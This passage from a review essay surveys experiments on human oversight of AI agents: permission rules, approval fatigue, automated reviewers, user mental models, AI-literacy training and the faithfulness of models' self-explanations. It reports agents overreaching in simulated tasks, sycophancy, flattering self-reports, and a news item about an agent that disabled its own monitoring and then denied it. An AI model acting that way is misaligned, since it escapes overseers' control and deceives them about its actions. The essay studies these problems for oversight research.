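The group faced 245 overreach actions, seven per participant, and the software enforced the rules correctly every time. "Never" rules blocked 31 of the actions and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules sent the remaining 199 to the participants, who denied 66 and approved 133. Participants had therefore personally approved 90% of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

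Choosing "ask" was often reasonable, as the contents of each category show.

| Category | Required actions | Overreach actions | People who chose "ask" (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money | Book an airport ride | Buy travel insurance; buy a lounge pass | 31 |
| Send or publish | Reply to a dinner host; message a roommate; send a meeting invitation | Phone the airport; post publicly about the trip | 31 |
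| Delete | Trash a promotional email; remove a duplicate itinerary | Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 29 |
| Access private information | None | Read bank transactions; read private messages | 23 |

A "never" rule for sending would have stopped the phone call and the public post, but also three messages that the user needed. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked nothing the user needed that day, but only 10 people chose it, and the agent read someone's bank transactions or messages 36 times. If everyone had chosen "never" for this category and decided everything else as before, the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach, about as much as the automated-review group. Participants couldn't have known this, because they wrote their rules before seeing any of the day's actions.

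Yan suggests that people might be more willing to commit themselves if the rules were narrower, based on the recipient, the amount or the purpose. Yan's experiment did not test this, though more than half of the practitioners surveyed about coding agents wanted finer control over permissions. Narrower rules would take longer to write, and Yan's participants spent only about half a minute on all four of their rules.

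Participants did not always stick to their earlier preferences either. Before the simulated day, they had said how an assistant should handle examples such as reading private messages without a request. Later, the "ask" rules they wrote sent back 56 overreach actions of a kind that the same person had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, since a real proposal gives details that a general question leaves out.

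### Why the approval rate was so high

Participants in the standing-rules group approved 67% of the overreach actions that reached them, compared with 40% under runtime approval and 46% under automated review. The comparison is not quite fair because the most cautious people had chosen "never" for some categories, so they saw no prompts for those and couldn't lower the approval rate.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the standing-rules group still blocked the least overreach in total, even counting the cautious people and their "never" rules. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, since this group spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for the runtime-approval group, although the runtime-approval group also had to approve some very easy actions.

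Another possible objection is that some of the overreach was harmless. Nearly everyone approved the phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, including all 31 people in the standing-rules group who saw the prompt, and many users would welcome such a call. Without it, approval rates fall to 61% for the standing-rules group, 32% for the runtime-approval group and 40% for the automated-review group, so the gap remains. But Yan defines overreach by what the task required, and someone who approved a $12 insurance policy may simply have wanted it.

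People who have written rules may assume that anything that still reaches them has passed a check, or that an agent would propose only what the task needs. Either belief would be a folk theory worth correcting, but Yan did not measure what participants believed about the agent. The experiment therefore shows whether a control protects people, but not whether a wrong theory made the control fail.

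The experiment has other weaknesses. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and the simulated day lasted a few minutes. Yan assigned the first participants to the three designs at random but then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone. Among the 94 participants from the random phase, the standing-rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the runtime-approval group, so the later recruits do not explain the result. But only 16 of the 94 had written standing rules.

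Standing rules also had an advantage in the study that they might lack in a real product, because Yan had sorted every action into its category by hand. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort real tools into categories using their names, descriptions and input formats. With a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A user who had chosen "never" would have seen no sign that those tools were not blocked.

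The automated reviewer in the experiment flagged all seven overreach actions, but people then approved almost half of them. Blocking everything the reviewer flagged would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have stopped three of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport. Anthropic's system tries to reduce this problem by letting the agent look for another way after a block.

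### Approval fatigue

Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts. Someone who works with an agent all day may see hundreds and may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. The company reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a figure of 97%.

If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, an attentive user will approve 97 of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, without telling the testers what they were measuring. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers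 refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they blocked only six commands that the reviewer would have allowed. Anthropic wanted to justify making automated review the default. The testers were also not protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. But they would have to be far more careful to close a gap of that size.

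The testers did much worse than Yan's participants, who blocked about 60% of overreach under runtime approval. One likely reason is that more than a third of Yan's prompts were for overreach, which gave people a reason to stay alert, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Yan's prompts also described everyday actions in plain words, which are easier to read than a technical command. If these reasons are right, runtime approval would probably protect people less in long daily use than it did in Yan's simulation.

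According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan arrives at a natural stopping point and affects everything that follows, so users may think it is worth reading. Some of those rejections probably come from users who want a better plan and have no safety concern, so the 39% can't be used to measure vigilance.

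Tired users also write rules to make the prompts stop. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing any command to run without asking, and another 43% had rules such as "allow Python", which it considers nearly equivalent. A Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data over the internet, so a rule that allows any Python program allows all of these, which may surprise someone who thinks of Python as a single tool. Anthropic says many users write such rules for convenience, and some may know exactly what they are allowing. Claude Code's automated mode ignores these broad rules, so the commands still go to the reviewer.

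Yan's participants mostly wrote rules that didn't decide any permission requests, while many programmers wrote rules that were too broad. The programmers had worked with their agents for longer and had a stronger reason to want fewer interruptions.

Experienced users don't necessarily stop supervising, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes an earlier Anthropic study, in which experienced users more often let the agent act without approval but also interrupted it more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. Watching the whole could suit a long coding task, where a person can still redirect the agent, but it would not help with an email the agent has already sent.

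### Felt control and actual protection

Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control in all three designs, and the standing-rules group's ratings did not differ reliably from those of the other groups. People who let through 60% of the overreach felt about as much in control as those who let through 40%.

Vaccaro and colleagues had seen something similar with social media feeds in *The Illusion of Control* (2018), which used interviews and an online experiment to study feed settings. Some of the settings didn't do what their labels promised. In the experiment, one version of a slider that supposedly controlled the popularity of posts just shuffled them. People were more satisfied with their feeds when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, and users who do that won't report a broken control.

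The effect may be much weaker than it first seemed. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which 762 US adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake one, a nearly useless button or no control. In the 2018 experiment, a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new one, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

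Hsu and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the original study showed people ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider had the real benefit of giving them new posts to read. In the later study, people could keep scrolling. Fewer than a third of those who had a slider used it, and only those who used it were slightly more satisfied. The researchers estimate that using the fake slider raised the chance that someone felt in control from 8% to 12%. A control that does nothing can therefore still make some people feel in control, but it doesn't reliably make people much happier.

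People can also feel less in control even as they become better protected. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did half of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other half. Participants could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

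People avoided ten of the 16 patterns more often when they supervised Operator than when they worked alone. For example, the share who avoided sharing their data through a ticked box rose from 33% to 80%. The rates were equal for four patterns and lower with Operator for two. The paper counts 14 improvements, apparently by including the ties. Many participants protected themselves by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't noticed the trick.

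In interviews, however, participants said they felt less in control, especially when Operator chose a product without consulting them. Several looked only at the item or browser tab that the agent had picked. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent acted as it did.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from human oversight, because when the researchers tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People supervising Operator did worst on those same five, with avoidance rates from 25% to 82%. These percentages are rough, since only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition.

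Helping to build an agent may also make people trust it too much. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK helped create agents that would state their preferences about home energy. A language model drafted a description of each person from a survey, and the person corrected it in an interview. Participants then compared the agent's answers to a few questions with their own. When an answer was too far off, the interviewer updated the description and ran the same test again.

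Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. Fell then put new questions to the people and the agents separately, and agreement ranged from nearly complete to very poor. The agents never gave a neutral answer, though some people did. Some agents supported slowing down electric-car charging when little renewable power was available, while the people they represented opposed it. The reverse never happened. Those people worried about needing the car in an emergency, a concern the interviews hadn't covered. The agents talked more about the benefits to the electricity grid.

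Fell calls participation an "overtrust engine". People saw how the agent had incorporated their details, they wanted it to succeed because they had helped to make it, and most had seen it give good answers by the end of the interview. This explanation is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that received an agent without helping to design it, so it can't show that participation caused the trust. People's opinions on unfamiliar energy schemes also shift from one day to the next, which would lower the agreement even for a good agent.

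The participants had a sensible reason to trust their agents, since they had tested them and fixed the errors they found. But rerunning a question after correcting the description mainly shows that the correction worked for that question. For example, one agent learned that its owner opposed discounted energy tariffs for struggling households, and later opposed another proposal on the same grounds, even though its owner was neutral about it.

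## Experiments that teach users how a system works

The permission experiments gave people different controls without trying to change their beliefs. Other researchers give everyone the same controls but teach only some participants, chosen at random, how the system works. If the two groups then behave differently, that is evidence that the lesson caused the difference. Most of these experiments show that a short lesson can correct people's beliefs. Fewer measure whether the people who learned more also caught more of the system's mistakes.

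### A tutorial on a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind for their 2012 paper. They built an internet radio service called AuPair, which played music by artists similar to one the user named. Users could adjust a station by rating songs, by telling it to prefer or avoid music that matched certain descriptive words, or by ruling out, say, everything from the 1980s. All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on these controls. Thirty had another 15 minutes on how AuPair worked internally, such as how it judged that two artists were similar and where the descriptive words came from. Everyone then used the service for five days.

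People who had the extra tutorial scored higher on questions about AuPair, both straight afterward and five days later. The others' scores hardly changed as they used the service, but their average confidence in their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, level with the tutored group. Someone who uses an agent every day could likewise grow more confident in their theory of how it works without the theory getting any better.

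It is less clear that the tutorial got anyone better music. The two groups did not differ reliably in how satisfied they were with AuPair's playlists. The benefits that Kulesza and colleagues emphasize are correlations. People whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but improvement in understanding accounted for only about 7% of the variation in that rating. The causation could also run the other way, since people who were getting on well with AuPair may have explored it more and so learned more. Kulesza and colleagues reply that making more adjustments went with improved understanding only among people who had had the tutorial (a correlation of 0.39, against 0.01 for the rest). But with about 30 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size between two correlations.

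The AuPair study could not test oversight because only the listener can say whether a song was a bad choice, so the researchers had no list of errors for people to catch. They wrote the tutorial by going through everything a user could do and describing how the recommender would respond, which later lessons often fail to do. A tutored listener could therefore work out that an unusual word such as "Merseybeat" would steer a station better than a common one such as "oldies".

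### Knowing where a system fails

A person can understand how a system works without knowing when it will make mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) separate these two kinds of knowledge and study only the second. They use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

In one experiment, online workers played a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to mark each passing object as defective. A worker who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press "compute" to get the true answer, which paid nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile on average only if Marvin had less than a 20% chance of being wrong. The researchers chose at random what counted as a defect, so workers could learn when to distrust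 Marvin but not how to do the job themselves.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust Marvin's recommendations on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. It took her several dozen rounds to work out that color made no difference. After that she made the right choice every time, though she knew nothing about how Marvin reached its recommendations.

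Workers earned less when the pattern of errors was more complicated or the objects had more features. They also had trouble learning the pattern when some errors fell outside it. When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the pattern, and was wrong about 85% of those, the share of workers who chose correctly rose over time. When it was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, the share barely rose and stayed close to half. The best strategy was the same in both versions, because accepting Marvin's recommendation on an object outside the pattern still earned one cent on average. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, so most people may learn more slowly than the workers in these results.

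Agents probably fail often in some kinds of task and occasionally in all the others. Suppose an agent that books travel tends to get dates wrong when a flight crosses midnight. A user who has noticed this can check the date on every overnight flight without knowing why the error happens, but a user who knows that the agent is a language model connected to tools may have no reason to check overnight flights in particular. Structural knowledge helps most when the failure follows from the mechanism. For example, someone who knows that the software replaces old messages with a summary in long sessions can guess that an early instruction may disappear, as it apparently did in the inbox incident.

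Knowledge of where a system fails also goes out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that replacing an AI with a more accurate one can make the human and the AI do worse together, if the new one errs on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. Companies often update the models behind agents, and users may not hear about it.

Workers in the game had to discover Marvin's errors by losing money. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) instead proposes giving people short descriptions of how an AI performs on different kinds of cases. An overall score is much less useful for this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that an everyday user may not know what to make of 85% accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

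An earlier attempt to teach people the patterns in a language model's errors on MMLU did not make them more accurate when they used the model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why. They judge whether a pattern is worth teaching by two measures:

- coverage = the model's wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all its wrong answers
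- error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 problems wrong, and 30 of those errors are among the 80 problems about fractions. The pattern "fractions" has a coverage of 0.3, because it includes 30 of the 100 errors, and an error ratio of 0.6, because the model gets 30 fraction problems wrong and 50 right. Stringham and colleagues count a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, which means the model gets at least a third of the pattern's problems wrong.

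On a set of school mathematics problems, the older model GPT-3.5-turbo had five such patterns, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if better models generally have fewer patterns, their users will have less to memorize and most of the remaining errors will be harder to predict.

In a user study, teaching people the patterns made them better at predicting whether the model would get a question right, but it did not make the person and the model more accurate together. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can correctly decide not to rely on the model and still be unable to solve the problem. This limitation matters less for some decisions about agents. For example, a user who suspects that an agent is about to pay the wrong amount can stop the payment without knowing the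 right amount.

### A writing assistant with planted errors

Rismani and colleagues came closer to testing oversight, because they planted the errors and could count how many got through. They recruited 48 people, with an average age of about 24, who knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had 15 minutes, or 20 on request, to write a cover letter of about 300 words for a customer service job. When a writer pressed Tab, the software displayed up to five continuations suggested by a language model. Before displaying them, it had the model rewrite two of the five so that each contained one grammar or spelling mistake. Writers could ignore the suggestions, insert one and edit it, or type guidance into an "Instruction Box".

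Beforehand, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, meant to give them a functional understanding. The other half watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained how the assistant worked, meant to give them a structural understanding. This second group learned that a language model generates likely continuations of the text, that the software filters these before showing them, and that the instructions change what the model receives.

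The longer video taught people more. For example, 79% of the structural group knew that the software filtered the suggestions, compared with 21% of the functional group. Rismani and colleagues expected the structural group to steer the assistant more, accept fewer faulty suggestions and write cleaner letters. The table gives some of their results. A p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference as large as the one observed if the videos had no effect, and researchers usually want it below .05.

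| Measure | Functional group | Structural group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions per request | 0.65 | 0.69 | .253 |
| Share of the letter the person typed | 61% | 58% | .305 |
| Share of accepted suggestions with a planted error | 14.6% | 22.6% | .084 |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | .015 |
| Ease of use, from 1 to 5 | 3.88 | 4.38 | .022 |

The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they asked the assistant for suggestions, edited them or gave it instructions. Both screened out some errors, since less than 40% of the suggestions they accepted were faulty, the share expected from picking at random. But the structural group seems to have screened less well. Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, found more to correct in its finished letters, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). The functional group's letters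 needed about five corrections per 300 words. If the two groups' scores were similarly spread out, the structural group's letters needed roughly two more. Two of the researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone and found no reliable differences between the groups.

### How much weight the result can bear

The experiment was small, and a pilot with eight people had found the opposite result. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted were faulty, compared with 11% for the structural group. Eight people are too few to establish anything, but Rismani and colleagues used the size of that difference to decide how many participants they needed. The main experiment was therefore big enough to detect only fairly large effects, and the effects found in small experiments tend to be overestimates.

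The researchers used a one-sided test, which suits a prediction in one direction, but the result went in the opposite direction. They should have used a two-sided test. The published figures imply a two-sided p-value of about .025, so the difference in corrections would still be statistically significant.

The figures on accepted suggestions are less reliable because they come from an exploratory analysis in which the researchers tested more than one measure without correcting for the added risk of a false positive. The difference in ease of use also does not meet the stricter threshold they set for their survey questions.

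The difference in native language between the groups may be the most serious problem. Two-thirds of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group. When the researchers took native language into account, the p-value for faulty suggestions accepted per word rose from .015 to .073. They report no such check for the finished letters, where it matters more because people typed about 60% of each letter themselves and Grammarly counted their mistakes along with the assistant's. Some of the extra corrections in the structural group could come from people writing in a second language.

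The assistant also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was already old when the paper appeared. This hardly affects the comparison between the groups, since the errors were deliberate, but it limits how far the result extends, because current models seldom misspell words. An agent is more likely to choose the wrong recipient or invent a figure, and a person can't spot those mistakes by checking the grammar.

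Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer video may have led to overtrust by making the assistant seem competent, so that people relied on it more. The survey did not ask about trust directly, so the main support is that the structural group found the assistant easier to use. This group also gave slightly higher ratings to the statement that the suggestions were error-free, but the difference was not reliable and both averages were near the bottom of the scale. In interviews, everyone said they had noticed errors, so any overtrust can't have been a belief that the assistant made no mistakes.

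Other explanations fit about as well. People who knew how their text shaped the suggestions may have focused on a suggestion's content and paid less attention to its spelling. They may also have decided, reasonably, that speed mattered more than polish in a practice letter. Or they may have been tired, since their video was more than twice as long. Five of the 24 people in the structural group, and nobody in the functional group, gave the wrong answer to a basic question about whether the assistant used AI, which fits this last explanation. Rismani and colleagues think the five misread the question, partly because of the longer video.

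Another possible explanation is that the lesson misled the structural group. It taught them that the software filters suggestions before showing them. The filter only removed duplicates and blocked content, but someone who hears about a filter may assume that it removes bad suggestions too. The lesson presumably left out the most helpful step, in which the software put mistakes into two out of five suggestions, because mentioning it would have ruined the experiment. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the explanation was sound but incomplete. No one has tested whether hearing about the filter misled people, but an experimenter could show the same video with and without that part.

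The experiment is weak evidence that structural understanding makes people worse overseers. It is somewhat stronger evidence that this kind of lesson doesn't help them much, because a large benefit should have shown up in the letters unless the difference in native language hid it.

The two groups felt equally in control, even though one let more errors through than the other. When interviewers asked why they felt in control, people in both groups mentioned being able to ask for suggestions only when they wanted them, reject them, and edit anything. A few people in the functional group wanted to know more, and one said, "I need to know where it is getting the information from". But people's sense of control seems to have come mostly from what the assistant let them do.

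### Machines, tools and companions

A lesson can also change what kind of thing people think a system is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three videos about language models, each under five minutes. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with something like intentions. In November 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge watched one of the videos or none, then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

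The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. People who watched it attributed more thinking and emotion to models, but not more bodily states such as tiredness. The machine and tool videos didn't lower the ratings below those of people who had watched nothing. These videos did make people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted, which is closer to a feeling of control than to a corrected belief. Trust in the models' answers was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31).

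In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight hard, two-choice factual questions, reading a response from a fictional AI called Theta before each answer. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can scuba dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

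The companion video again raised people's ratings of mental capacities, but the videos made almost no difference to how much people relied on Theta overall. People gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. They were no more likely to reject Theta's wrong answers than its right ones, and if anything agreed with it more often when it was wrong.

The videos' only effect on reliance involved responses that contradicted themselves. All groups relied on these less, but the drop was clearest among people who had seen the machine video, who agreed with 87% of consistent responses and 57% of contradictory ones. Across all the groups, the figures were 85% and 62%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine may keep people vigilant. That may be so, but distrusting contradictory responses could not by itself improve anyone's score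 in this experiment, because they were right exactly as often as consistent ones. The main analysis also did not test whether any video helped people reject wrong answers. A contradiction in an agent's report is a useful clue for its user, who gets no such clue when the agent consistently describes the wrong plan.

Using the AI also changed some beliefs. Among people who had seen the companion or tool video, those who answered the questions before rating language models rated the models lower on thinking than those who did the ratings first. Theta's contradictions were easy to see, but AuPair's users had no such clues, which may be why they learned so little from five days of listening.

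Reliance can also fall without any lesson about how a system works. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI when the researchers presented it as having values. Lower reliance is an improvement only if people reject what they should. A user who rejects a random tenth of an agent's actions relies on it less but doesn't oversee it any better.

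### Training in AI literacy

Schools and employers are more likely to offer general training in AI literacy than a lesson on one product. Recent trials show that such training can change what people know and how they use a chatbot, but there is less evidence that it helps them catch mistakes.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model in training. They then averaged a total of 55.2 on an AI-literacy questionnaire, against 51.4 for a control group. The biggest gain was on the item about data (5.51 against 4.41). They scored no higher on the items about recognizing AI persuasion and its influence, where the differences were about a tenth of a point. The exercise seems to have taught people where a model's abilities come from without making them feel better able to notice its influence on them.

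*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a more practical course, a two-hour workshop that improved how middle-school students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. The paper argues that training should cover both concepts and habits, such as challenging an unsatisfactory answer, because students who know how to question an explanation may not think to do so when a chatbot sounds confident. It also recommends measuring what students do as well as what they say about themselves. A 2025 preprint by Puppart and Aru bears more directly on catching errors, and its title gives a discouraging result: "Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations".

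Sometimes the mistake starts with the user. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the person they are talking to. Sixty people did survival exercises in which they ranked options by importance, first alone and then a final time after working with an AI assistant. They did this before and after training in how to write prompts, which for some focused on sycophancy.

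When people's own rankings contained errors, the errors carried over into the assistant's advice, making both the advice and the final rankings worse. After people were trained, the assistant copied their wrong rankings less and gave better advice, but some errors still got through. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that training alone may not be enough to make an AI's advice independent of the user's mistakes. People who use an agent to check their work face the same problem. Someone who asks "I've booked the 12th, that's right, isn't it?" may get agreement, whereas someone who asks the agent to find the date in the original invitation gives it less to agree with. Having the software start the check in a new session that doesn't contain the user's answer would be even safer, and would work for users who have had no training.

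### Making a wrong belief true

Designers can also change the system to fit users' beliefs instead of trying to change the beliefs. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024) had 63 people test three chatbots that answered questions about business travel. Some people expected to ask a precise question and get a direct answer, while others expected the chatbot to ask them questions first. A chatbot that adjusted to how each person phrased a question succeeded in 47 of 61 conversations. One that always answered immediately succeeded in 35 of 61, and one that always went through all its questions succeeded in 29 of 66.

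Those people wanted information about travel expenses, and nobody had to catch an error. But the approach would suit some beliefs about safety. If programmers think that a coding agent stays out of the files on Git's ignore list, a company could correct them, or it could make the belief true by having the software block every tool from reading those files. The block would protect people who never read the documentation. It would also hinder the agent when it needs a listed file, and it wouldn't help a programmer who believed the same about another company's agent.

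## Experiments on explanations that an AI system gives of itself

Few people are taught about agents before they start using one. When an agent does something odd, they can ask it why, and they often assume its answer describes what caused the action. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such answers are only sometimes accurate.

### How a self-explanation is generated

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the language model generates a likely answer from the conversation so far, which usually includes a record of the agent's tool calls. The model could explain the actions in another agent's log in the same way. The agent's answer about its own action may reflect what in the model led to that action, but this process doesn't guarantee that.

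Suppose an agent is tidying a folder and deletes a file called "budget_old". When the user asks why, it says the file duplicated a newer one. That is a sensible reason, and models learn from text that contains many like it. But the agent may never have opened either file, and may have deleted this one just because its name contained the word "old". A log can show whether the agent compared the files, but not whether the name mattered. The user could test that by renaming the file in a copy of the folder and running the task again a few times. If the agent now leaves the file alone, its explanation left out the cause.

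Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer, and plausible if it sounds reasonable. A reasoning trace is more likely to be faithful than an explanation the model generates afterward, because the trace comes first and can influence what the model does next. But the trace can also omit what determined the answer, and users may not see the full trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries.

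An agent can also be wrong about what it did. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. A log can show what an agent did, but its reasons are harder to check, so researchers have looked for indirect tests.

### Generic, flattering and unstable self-reports

One test is whether a model can predict its own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how nine language models behaved in nine sets of tests and asked the models to predict the results. One set measured how often a model abandons correct answers in different academic subjects when the user objects. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never do so. It did so more often in some subjects than in others, and the average behavior of other models was a better guide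 to which subjects than its own prediction.

The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and a model's actual behavior, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Basis for predicting a model's behavior | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Its prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
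| Its prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The word "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. The three most advanced models showed no clear improvement in describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn how AI assistants behave from text about them, and that nothing in training rewards models for tracking their own tendencies.

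If this is right, a user who asks an agent "Would you ever delete something without checking with me?" and is told no has mostly learned how people expect AI assistants to behave. The user would learn more about the agent by testing it on a copy of the files. The study is weaker evidence about why an agent took one particular action, because it tested predictions about general tendencies.

Agents also describe how a task is going, and these descriptions can change even when the task hasn't. For *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), Szeider gave four models an impossible task, in which the software rejected every submission for a new reason. With each tool call, the model had to describe its state and rate its strain from 1 to 7. One tool was described as clearing "internal buffers" and restoring the system to normal, but it only returned a success message. After using it,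 models lowered their strain ratings by 1.17 points on average, a larger drop than after a tool with a neutral description. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic", although it was no closer to finishing.

The effect persisted in two of the four models even when they were instructed to ignore such language and report only on the task. The researcher required these ratings, so they may differ from what an agent reports unprompted. But people who use an agent's remarks about its progress to decide when to step in should check the progress itself.

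A convincing account of a mistake is also weak evidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and several models gave it to an adult. DeepSeek V4 did worst. It matched 23% of answers correctly, when guessing would average 33%, and its mean stated confidence was 88%. After Lee revealed the true ages, DeepSeek V4 also gave the most self-critical explanations, using a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114, far more often than any other model.

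Lee calls these explanations "non-corrective" in the subtitle, but the study did not test whether explaining a mistake prevents the next one. Each session was separate, so no model had access to its earlier explanation. The study also used only three exam answers, chosen to contradict a stereotype. Still, it suggests a practical problem for users, because an agent that apologizes and correctly diagnoses its error may repeat it in the next session unless the software has saved the lesson or the user has set a rule.

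### Evidence of limited introspection

Some self-reports depend on what is happening inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's internal activity and checking whether its reports changed too. In this method, called concept injection, Lindsey recorded the model's activity while it processed text about a concept, or text in a certain style such as capital letters, and then subtracted its activity on comparable ordinary text. This left a pattern associated with that concept or style. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

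In one trial with the capitals pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something to do with loudness or shouting. It reported an injection before it had generated any text that could have revealed it. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey added the pattern at the right place and strength. Even in successful trials, the model could have invented the rest of its answer. For instance, nothing showed that it was accurate when it described an injected thought as standing out "unnaturally".

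Another experiment comes closer to a user asking "Why did you do that?" Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if the model had written it, and then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its internal activity before the word appeared, which is evidence of introspection. But the model was also claiming to have intended a word that Lindsey had inserted.

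The two most capable models that Lindsey tested did best, and both are now old, so current models may do better. But explaining a decision requires much more than noticing one planted concept. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations, and that introspection usually failed in these experiments. Users have no way to tell which answers are accurate.

### Predicting what a model will do next

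An explanation could improve a user's mental model by helping them predict what the system will do, even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model works. Researchers measure this with counterfactual simulatability, which is how often a person correctly predicts the model's answers to variations on a case they have already seen. Comparing people's accuracy with and without the explanation shows how much it helped.

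Suppose an email agent archives a newsletter and says it did so because the newsletter was more than 30 days old. In fact, the agent archives anything from a sender the user has never answered. Without the explanation, the user would have guessed that the agent archives newsletters and keeps everything else. Five more emails arrive in the test.

| New email | What the agent does | Guess without the explanation | Prediction from the explanation |
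|---|---|---|---|
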